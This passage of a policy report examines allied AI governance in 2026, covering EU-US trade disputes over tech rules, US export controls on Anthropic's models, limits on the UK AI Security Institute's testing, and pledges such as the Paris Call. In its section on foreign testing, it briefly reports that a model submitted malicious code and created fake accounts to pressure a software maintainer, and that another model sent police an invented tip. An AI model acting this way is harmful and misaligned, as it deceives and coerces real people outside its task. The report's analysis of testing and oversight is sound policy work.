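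The talks did not prevent a confrontation. On 21 July, 25 members of Congress asked the president for trade investigations, according to *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million. *Trump Threatens Huge Retaliatory Tariffs on the EU* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Google was fined for displaying its own shopping, hotel and travel services more prominently than those of competitors, and for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its store. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply.

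The next day President Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to the German broadcaster DW, he came to rely on such investigations after the Supreme Court ruled that his earlier, nearly worldwide tariffs exceeded his authority.

A trade consultant quoted by Feng said that this kind of retaliation usually falls on industries unconnected to the original dispute. This adds to the pressure, because if Brussels enforces a rule against Google and Washington taxes European steel, steelmakers and their workers have a reason to lobby for a softer digital rule. In October, the digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026) shared a POLITICO report that the Americans had repeated that they would not lower tariffs on steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement. According to the report, the Commission had passed the message to national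 governments. The Commission declined to comment.

Some tariff disputes are not about technology. In November the US trade representative's office announced Section 301 findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). Feng (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Swings the Section 301 Tariff Stick Again* that the proposed tariff on the EU was 15%, the same as the ceiling in the trade deal the two sides reached in July 2025. The European Commission denied that Europe was a source of the excess capacity. By 1 December steel tariffs had reached 50% and the deal was under pressure, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026).

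Europe has been firmer about enforcing its digital rules than about the rest of its regulation. It fined Google despite months of threats. But Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reported in August that Europe had already narrowed its laws on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains under pressure from businesses, and that the United States complained this was not enough.

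The EU had strong reasons of its own to delay the AI Act, so the delay was probably more than another concession to Washington. The American vice president, JD Vance, had warned European leaders against heavy AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but European companies also wanted more time, and the standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards setting out how to comply. Raposo traces the official language about competitiveness to Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report urged the EU to reduce regulation. The EU also kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to the large American developers. If it had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would probably have delayed those rules first.

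### The case for rival rulebooks

Competition between governments can be useful because nobody yet knows which AI rules work. If all the allies shared a single rulebook, any mistake in it would apply in every country, and it could be hard to change. The European Commission proposed its revision of the AI Act in November 2025 and Parliament adopted it the following June, which is quick for a major law. The EU would have needed much longer if it had also had to persuade the United States, Britain and Japan.

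*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* contrasts the spread of one regulatory model with an approach in which governments share broad aims, try different ways of reaching them, compare the results and revise their rules. Under that approach, Japan's use of advice and the EU's use of fines are two experiments. If advice prevents as much harm as fines do, the EU can switch to it and save its companies some money.

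Separate rules make it less likely that every ally ends up with a bad one. Suppose any new rule has a 30% chance of being bad. If four allies share one rule, there is a 30% chance that all four have a bad rule. If each writes its own and their mistakes are independent, that chance falls below 1%. The average number of allies with a bad rule is the same at first, but those that chose badly can copy one that chose well.

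On the same figures, four separate rules carry a 76% chance that at least one is bad, and this is much worse when harm crosses borders. A bad rule for software that sorts job applications mostly hurts applicants in the country that wrote it, and the other three countries can learn from the mistake. A bad rule for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may endanger all four. Allies therefore have good reason to experiment with rules on hiring or lending, but much less reason to experiment with minimum safeguards for the most dangerous models.

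These experiments are also probably not fully independent, because governments read each other's drafts and hear from the same companies. Allied governments can learn little from an experiment unless they measure its results in the same way. If Japan counts only the AI accidents that companies choose to report and the EU counts every one that its law covers, Japan will look safer even if it isn't. So even supporters of competing rules need some common standards, at least for measuring and reporting harm.

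The EU's rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, so the first useful comparison with Britain or Japan is unlikely before 2029. By then, the models that the rules were written for will be several generations old.

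## What happened when the United States restricted its allies' access to AI models in 2026?

Late on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep them from all foreign nationals, with no exception for allies. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). A company can fairly easily block access from a whole country, but a login does not show the user's nationality. Anthropic said the order's scope forced it to cut off Americans too.

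### Eighteen days of export controls

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, explained the restrictions in a letter to Anthropic that Reuters obtained. He feared that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Mythos 5 is the more advanced model and specialises in cybersecurity. Fable 5 has safeguards that limit its use for some of the same work, such as finding flaws in software.

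Anthropic believed the government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the order. Allied governments therefore had to rely on Anthropic and the press for its terms.

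The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that Fable 5 would now fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging.

By then the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of partners that the government approved, according to reports on 25 June. A source quoted in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said that OpenAI and the administration considered the model to be "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request meant that American customers, as well as foreign ones, now needed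 the government's approval.

### Who is a "trusted partner"?

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the controls were in force. Delegates discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which the United States would let use its frontier models. These discussions were mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. According to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), one diplomatic source said the partners could be countries or companies.

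The Europeans were worried because cybersecurity experts thought Mythos could make attacks on banks much worse, and no European bank had access to it. At a working lunch with leaders and technology executives, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that sharing was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are interconnected. The National reported that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, conceded that Europe also had to catch up. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, led the talks on access and discussed options with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

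Allied governments can have much more influence over access to AI models when the partners are countries rather than companies. If France is a partner, its government can decide which hospitals and banks need a model most, and the United States has to negotiate the terms with it. The French government may have no say if American officials instead choose companies one at a time.

Macron said after the summit that he expected progress within weeks. A programme for companies followed. In mid-July two people told the business channel CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then Anthropic had chosen the early users of Mythos itself, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar scheme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026) reported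 in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that both companies' lists of early users now needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle.

The White House disputed this. An official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. That may be legally true, but the government had just forced one developer to withdraw its best models, so others would think hard before refusing a request from the same officials.

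On 4 August the Trump administration met technology leaders to settle how it would review models before release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review would cover only closed models, which developers keep under their own control, and that it was unclear whether the White House would publish the details.

By September companies were competing to become trusted partners, because members could use the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, but nobody outside the administration understood how it worked. The phrase from Evian was still in use, but without the part that mattered most to allied governments. There is no sign that any of them became a trusted partner as a country, and a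 bank in Munich or Osaka could not find out how to qualify.

### The dispute over British testing

Since 2023 the leading developers had voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before release. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The company said that only certain American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. OpenAI did let the institute test its new model, Astra, that week.

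Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report the next day. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists these among the models that the institute would not get to test.

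Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. It is less clear what OpenAI did, because the company declined to comment. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

It is also uncertain whether the White House made its request before Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the request prompted the restriction, but the model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. Either the White House made the request before the release and it was reported later, or Anthropic restricted the model for another reason. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", which makes an earlier request more likely. The British test of Astra is consistent with that statement, since American testers could have examined the model first.

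The official said that the developers were "American companies" and that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's article *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Fear of a leak could justify a short delay while Americans repair their systems, but an objection to foreign interference would still apply after the repairs.

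On 11 October The Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that Washington had dropped its objection after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and that the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal gave Britain no right to test models, because developers still take part voluntarily, and Washington could object again to the next one.

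### The San Francisco Declaration

Five weeks later Britain joined the United States in promising to protect AI technology from China. They signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The other eight signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Early reports counted nine governments instead of ten because they relied on a Financial Times article whose list left out Singapore.

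The signatories agreed to better protect AI technology that would give another state a military or intelligence advantage if stolen or illegally acquired. They will also identify vulnerable infrastructure and share information about where they depend too much on one supplier. These details come from InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

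Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, pointed out that the know-how to design a chip, the machine that makes it and the port it ships from can be in different countries. A thief can target whichever is least guarded, so protection against theft is close to a weakest-link good.

Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still listed ten signatories. It asked how the partners would finance and monitor their commitments, which include a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small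 circle".

Membership in the circle does not seem to include access to models. The reported terms contain no promise that a government that guards American technology well will be allowed to use or test the best of it. A signatory may have a better claim to be called trustworthy, but it had no promise of access in June or September, and the declaration apparently did not add one.

### Washington's security case

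A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. Attackers need only one unrepaired flaw, so even a few weeks' head start helps defenders greatly. But the more people who can use the model during those weeks, the more likely a hostile government is to get hold of it.

This argument also explains why an emergency order might cover allies. A Russian intelligence officer could borrow or steal an account in London as easily as one in New York. Admitting customers from dozens of friendly countries would have created many more accounts to steal when officials believed that the safeguards on Fable 5 might fail. The order's inclusion of foreign employees was consistent with American export law, which has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Some Europeans sympathized with Washington.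 Uljan Sharka of the European AI company Domyn did not blame Trump, and said that Anthropic had forced the government to act by describing its own models as highly capable of finding software flaws.

Foreign testing carries its own risk. In July Britain's institute found that models had acted against real people outside its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a piece of software and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Nobody was harmed, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), but the institute called the incident serious. American officials did not cite it as a reason for their request, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not linked it to the decision on Mythos 5.1. A similar failure occurred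 in one of Anthropic's own tests, when Claude tried to send the police a tip about a murder it knew nothing about.

The June order becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts. A blanket ban makes sense while a company works out how to check its users or repair a safeguard, but it restricts the British health service as much as the Russian army. It also leaves allies' banks without a tool for finding security flaws in their own systems. If attackers then break into a bank in Frankfurt, some of the losses may spread to New York.

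The US controls also apply only to American models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are open-weight and so can be downloaded by anyone, performed about as well on cybersecurity as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute put the gap between leading open-weight and closed models at six to ten months through most of 2025. On those figures, withholding a model from foreigners delays their access to similar capabilities by several months at best. That can be enough time to repair important systems, so the case for a short delay is stronger than the case for a lasting ban.

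Theft could shorten the delay further. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, said in October that the AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, a government worried about Chinese intelligence should probably put more effort into the developers' security than into keeping models from British officials.

### Access and knowledge

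Access to a model that runs on its developer's computers is a club good, because the developer can cut off any user at any time. The order of 12 June showed that this control is complete but can be crude, since the company had to cut off everyone to cut off foreigners quickly.

Knowledge of a model's dangers can spread to people without access to the model. The British institute published its report on the July incident and, in October, a study of why the model had behaved as it did. A developer in Seoul that never had access to Mythos can use both to make its own tests safer. Developers can also repair flaws that the institute reports to them privately. By keeping Mythos 5.1 from Britain, Anthropic therefore gave up whatever its American customers might have gained from a second set of tests.

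How much they would have gained depends on what American testers had already found. Two teams that run the same tests will mostly find the same flaws. But the teams have different staff, methods and questions, so one may find an important flaw that the other missed.

### Does the theory of alliances fit?

Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts that the largest ally will pay for most of a shared good while smaller allies free-ride. At first sight, nearly the reverse happened in AI testing. A smaller ally had built what Bloomberg called the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and the United States, the largest ally, then restricted that body's work.

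Part of the case does fit. Like Portugal with its army, Britain supplies more than its size would suggest because it also gets private benefits. Its ministers learn early about possible threats to British hospitals and banks, and its tests give it a voice in international discussions that its AI industry would not. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards.

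The United States was also testing AI models. Its government has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But its testing centre had stopped publishing research by November, so other countries could learn less from the American tests than from the British ones.

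Olson and Zeckhauser's theory explains the refusal itself less well. In their theory, another unit of a shared good never hurts the largest ally, so that ally would never turn down a unit that somebody else was paying for. The theory also assumes that each ally can supply the good by itself, as Luxembourg can raise a battalion without American soldiers. Britain can hire excellent testers, but it cannot test an unreleased American AI model unless an American company provides it.

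An invented example shows how a security risk could change the calculation. Suppose a British test has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw that American tests missed. Finding it before release would bring the world's users 40 units of benefit, including 15 for Americans. Sharing the model also carries a 2% chance of a leak, which would do the United States 100 units of harm, or 50 if American officials repair their own systems first. If the British test comes after release, finding the flaw would bring only half the benefit, because the flaw would already have had time to do harm.

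| | Share at once | Share after repairs, before release | Share after repairs and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected benefit to everyone** | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Expected benefit to the United States** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| **Expected cost of a leak** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Net result for the United States** | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| **Net result for everyone** | +2 | +3 | +1 |

With these numbers, the allies as a group always gain from the British test, but the United States gains only if it repairs its own systems first and Britain still gets the model before release. A rule that American testers go first can therefore benefit everyone if it includes a deadline. The White House's request had no reported deadline. Both companies had launched their September models two days before the request became public, so the most useful time for a British test had already passed.

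The same example suggests that Britain could have changed Washington's mind by improving security at the institute, which would lower the chance of a leak. If that chance fell from 2% to 1%, the United States would gain 0.5 even by sharing immediately. By October the institute had done extensive work on the security and monitoring of its tests. The reports credit Narayan's lobbying for the reversal but do not give his arguments, so he may have offered assurances about security or may have called in a favour.

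A desire for control would also explain some of these events. If officials had cared only about leaks, they could have published security requirements and let any ally that met them receive the models. Instead, they kept the rules for trusted partners private, and one of their two stated reasons for going first was that the companies were American. But they asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban, and they dropped the delay within weeks. The evidence is thin, but it fits a government that was worried about security and also liked deciding who got access.

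Either motive gives smaller allies a reason to spend less on testing. Suppose an institute costs 60 a year and produces benefits worth 70 when it has access to the newest models. If it expects to lose access one year in five and produce nothing useful that year, its average benefit falls to 56, less than its cost. Britain's institute is in a stronger position because it can still study released and open-weight models.

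Allies may prefer to spend the money on their own technology. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, thinks the June order accelerated an existing desire for independence among the other G7 members. Chief executives of AI companies from every member country attended the session at Evian, and Bitter reads their attendance as a sign of this desire. Bitter also cites programmes such as the EU's InvestAI, but the EU announced InvestAI in February 2025, well before the order. At the same summit, the leaders agreed to share data and "impartial evaluations" of AI models and to work towards common ways of assessing them. About three months later, the US government asked American developers to keep new models from British evaluators.

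## How far has voluntary coordination among allies got?

The G7's promise at Evian to share evaluations of AI models was voluntary, like almost everything that allied governments have agreed about AI standards. A government or company that breaks such a promise risks little except its reputation. The promise may still be worth having if it changes what people do. So it helps to ask of each arrangement who takes part, what it requires, who checks, and what has changed since it began. The first three questions have short answers for the five main arrangements:

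| | Who takes part | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC standards on AI** | National standards bodies, including China's | Nothing, until a firm adopts a standard | Private auditors, if the firm wants a certificate |
| **European standards for the AI Act** | National bodies of 34 countries | Nothing, but following them will make it easier to show compliance | National authorities, once the law applies |
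| **G7 Hiroshima code** | Developers that volunteer | A public report on their practices | Nobody |
| **Network of testing institutes** | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing; members choose which tests to join | Members compare results |
| **Paris Call** | At first, six governments and ten companies | Some outside testing, shutdown mechanisms, sharing of incident reports | Nobody |

### Late standards

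In 2025, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC followed ISO/IEC 42001 with two standards, one on assessing an AI system's impact and one on auditing AI management systems. None of the three limits what a frontier model may do. Fort points out that ISO and IEC wait for members to propose projects rather than setting their own agenda, and that they typically revise a standard only every five years.

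Companies use ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic, for example, obtained a certificate in January 2025. This is the most closely checked of the five arrangements, because an outside auditor has to visit and can refuse the certificate. But there is little evidence on whether certified companies release safer models.

The European record is worse. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, got there six months after the deadline. That same month the two bodies agreed to let late drafts skip the final vote if they passed the enquiry.

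A committee that nobody could compel to finish thus helped delay the EU's binding rules for high-risk systems. Companies that wanted the law delayed had no reason to hurry the drafting, and companies did much of it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the European committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Nobody has shown that the companies went slow on purpose, and the newness of the subject and the need for consensus would also explain a long delay.

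### Paying people to attend

Standards bodies do not pay the experts who write standards, so someone else has to. If an expert costs £100,000 a year to employ, works on one committee for a fifth of the year and needs £10,000 a year for travel, the committee seat costs £30,000 a year, or £100,000 over the 40 months that ISO/IEC 42001 took to develop. A large developer would hardly notice that expense, but a consumer group with an annual income of £500,000 would be spending 6% of it on one seat.

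Public funding is a cheap remedy, since on the same figures a government could support 50 experts for £1.5 million a year. The EU already gives grants to European experts who take part in digital standards work, and it subsidises organisations that represent consumers and trade unions in that work.

Funding people to attend standards meetings does not guarantee them influence, as the financial advisers in the Origo consortium found. Governments might also choose experts who will defend the national industry. Fort suggests that the AI safety institutes send their own staff instead. The institutes have technical knowledge and a public mandate, and they don't depend on selling copies of the standard.

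### The Hiroshima code

Japan began the Hiroshima AI Process while chairing the G7 in 2023, and that October the process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing models before and after release, publishing their limitations and helping users recognise AI-generated content. At first it was hard to tell which developers were following it.

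The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, tried to fix this in February 2025 with a seven-part questionnaire for developers, whose answers it publishes. Only twenty organisations had reported by that spring, but they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large Japanese firms, and together accounted for a large share of frontier development.

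The reports put information from rival companies in one place, under the same headings, but they are still hard to compare because companies answer in their own words. Two developers can both write that they test for biological risks, even if one hired specialists for three months and the other ran an automated quiz overnight. Readers would learn far more if companies were asked for the number of expert hours, tests failed and releases delayed, though companies would object more to those questions.

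The OECD does not check whether the answers in developers' reports are true, but others can to a limited extent. An employee may contradict a published claim, and American consumer law lets the government act against companies that deceive the public. Lying in a report is therefore riskier for a developer than saying nothing, which also gives developers a reason to write vaguely or not report at all.

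### Testing together

The international network of government AI safety institutes, launched in San Francisco in November 2024, has run several joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts when summarising a text, and on its performance in several languages. The main aim was to find out whether the three institutes could run the same test in the same way.

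In the second exercise, published in June 2025, testers put harmful requests to two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English. Language models graded the answers but made mistakes, so people had to check the grading. A British or American institute working alone would have found it hard to recruit the native speakers needed, whereas the members could divide the work among themselves. A third exercise, published the following month, covered AI agents, including their use for fraud and cyberattacks.

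These are real results, and the network's later guide to good testing practice covers some of the same problems. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so the institutes did not need permission from developers. The exercises did not address whether one ally may test another's unreleased model, the question that caused trouble in September 2026.

The members have also narrowed their purpose. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute and the network dropped the word "safety" from their names later that year. These changes were partly a response to the new American administration, which disliked the term, and they probably helped the network survive. Agreeing on how to measure something is mostly a coordination problem, and a government that thinks AI rules are excessive can still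 want accurate measurements.

The best evidence that testing makes a difference comes from one member, Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Safety non-profits in other countries have adopted the institute's testing tools.

### Three groups for three kinds of standard

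Fort proposed three ways for such institutes to help write international standards, and rated each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely people would trust the result, and how much expertise it would have:

| Who would take part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, all allies or partners** | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
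| **The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories** | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| **All the countries in the ISO/IEC committee** | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

Fort does not ask governments to choose only one of the three groups. The same institutes could work in all of them and keep the results consistent. A small group could also write a standard first and then pass it to the large one. ISO and IEC have a fast track that lets some existing standards go straight to the enquiry vote. ISO/IEC 42001 took about 27 months to reach that vote.

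The first group looks weaker than it did in 2024. Fort treated the Seoul signatories as like-minded, but two years later the largest signatory asked its companies to withhold new models from another. The remaining ten could still agree on thresholds, because doing so doesn't require access to anyone's model. But most of the developers they want to cover would be American, and would follow the thresholds only if they chose to or if the ten made compliance a condition of sale.

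### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, to agree on a declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments among the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups.

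The declaration was open to new signatures. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the signatories but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not.

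Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could therefore sign without changing what it does. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute two months earlier, and this wording would probably have allowed it to do so again.

In another, stricter passage, the signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation by a third party. That could matter a great deal in a country whose authorities have recognised a demanding standard, but without one the signatories have nothing to comply with.

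The promise on incident alerts is also firmer in its aim than in its details. The signatories called rapid alert systems essential, but they only recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A company that discovers its agents have broken into a hospital's computers therefore has no designated place to report it and no deadline for doing so.

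Two commitments are easier to check. Developers agreed to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If the repository exists in a year and includes unflattering results, the declaration will have achieved something.

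The United States did not sign Macron's Paris Call, although the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and China did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which did sign, are American, so much of the frontier industry has made promises that its own government has not. If the US government asks those companies to do something else, as it did in September, they will probably do what it asks.

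CeSIA, a French research centre on AI safety, criticised the declaration as weak because it contains no shared limits on risk. It had made a similar complaint in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") about the summit in New Delhi earlier in the year, where delegations from more than 80 countries produced a declaration organised around seven "chakras".

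CeSIA is plainly right about enforcement. The missing limits are a harder matter, because Anthropic, Mistral and the government of Bahrain would have had to agree on how much risk is too much. A declaration that required such agreement might have drawn only a few signatures. Shared reporting could come first and make limits easier to write later, but someone would still have to write them.

Companies have since signed an even more general set of principles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles in early December, after two months of negotiation that began with an invitation from King Charles. Google signed within a month of staying out of the Paris Call.

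### One test for two countries

Allies can cooperate in a more practical way by accepting each other's tests. This is called mutual recognition, and it requires no common law and no penalty. Suppose that Britain and Japan both begin to require a biological risk test before a company may sell a frontier model, and that a developer wants to sell in both. It might work like this:

1. The two governments agree on what the test must cover. Their institutes then test the same trial model, with some known flaws planted in it, and compare what they find.
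2. The developer gives the British institute access to its model. The institute runs the test and issues a certificate that names the exact version, its safeguards and the date.
3. The developer sends the certificate to Tokyo. Japanese officials confirm that the model on sale is the one that Britain tested.
4. The Japanese institute tests only what Britain could not test well, such as whether the safeguards hold in Japanese.
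5. If the developer changes the model substantially, the certificate lapses. If either country discovers a serious flaw, it tells the other and may suspend sales.

The savings grow with the number of countries. If a full test costs £2 million and five countries each demand one, the developer pays £10 million. If one country runs the full test and the other four run local checks at £100,000 each, it pays £2.4 million. The developer also has to show an unreleased model to fewer people, which should appeal to a government worried about leaks.

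When institutes accept each other's tests instead of repeating them, they also lose the chance to catch flaws the first institute missed. If each institute independently finds 80% of serious flaws, two together find 96%. The institutes could recover some of this loss by specialising. Britain might test for biological risks and Japan for cyber risks, with each accepting the other's results.

The greater danger is that developers will take their models to the most lenient tester. The first step includes planted flaws for this reason, and the institutes would need to repeat the exercise regularly.

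Governments already recognise each other's security labels and certificates for other digital products. Singapore has agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea to recognise security labels for devices such as smart cameras. About 30 countries accept each other's certificates for secure computer products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. In 2014 its members limited automatic acceptance mostly to the less demanding levels of testing, to make results more comparable. Allies may well similarly recognise each other's routine AI tests long before they rely on a foreign test for biological weapons risks.

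Britain's AI tests are currently voluntary and Japan does not require any, so a certificate from one country would not spare a developer any required tests in the other. Mutual recognition of tests becomes valuable only when governments or large customers start to demand them.

### Different rules with the same result

Mutual recognition is simplest when both countries want the same thing tested. "Functional equivalence" goes further: a government accepts another country's different rules because they achieve the same result. The EU does this with privacy, letting personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers essentially equivalent to its own. The EU and Japan have accepted each other's privacy laws on this basis since 2019.

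California's law on frontier AI includes a version of the idea. State officials may designate a federal rule on incident reporting as a substitute if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer could then file one report instead of two.

Whether two rules are equivalent depends on their purpose. California requires companies to report a serious incident within 15 days, while New York requires it within 72 hours. The difference hardly matters if the purpose is to learn lessons and publish them, but a report on the fifteenth day is nearly useless for warning other companies about an attack that is still spreading.

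Governments therefore have to agree on the result and on how to measure it. They can do this for a reporting deadline, but it is much harder to say whether an annual audit in Illinois prevents as much harm as the EU's duty to assess and reduce serious risks, because nobody has measured what either prevents. Without such evidence, officials will tend to call rules equivalent when they trust the other government or want a trade deal.

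Equivalence can also end suddenly. The EU's highest court struck down two data arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Thousands of companies had relied on each. An AI developer that built its compliance around an equivalence decision would run the same risk.

### Do pledges change anything?

The strongest evidence that voluntary commitments can change what companies do comes from the AI summit in Seoul. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February, and four more joined later. Three companies had published a framework before the Seoul summit, and by spring 2025 the evaluator METR counted 12. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the days before the deadline, which suggests that they would not have done so without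 the commitment.

But eight of the 20 had published nothing that METR counted, and they faced no penalty. Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and no official body existed to decide who was right.

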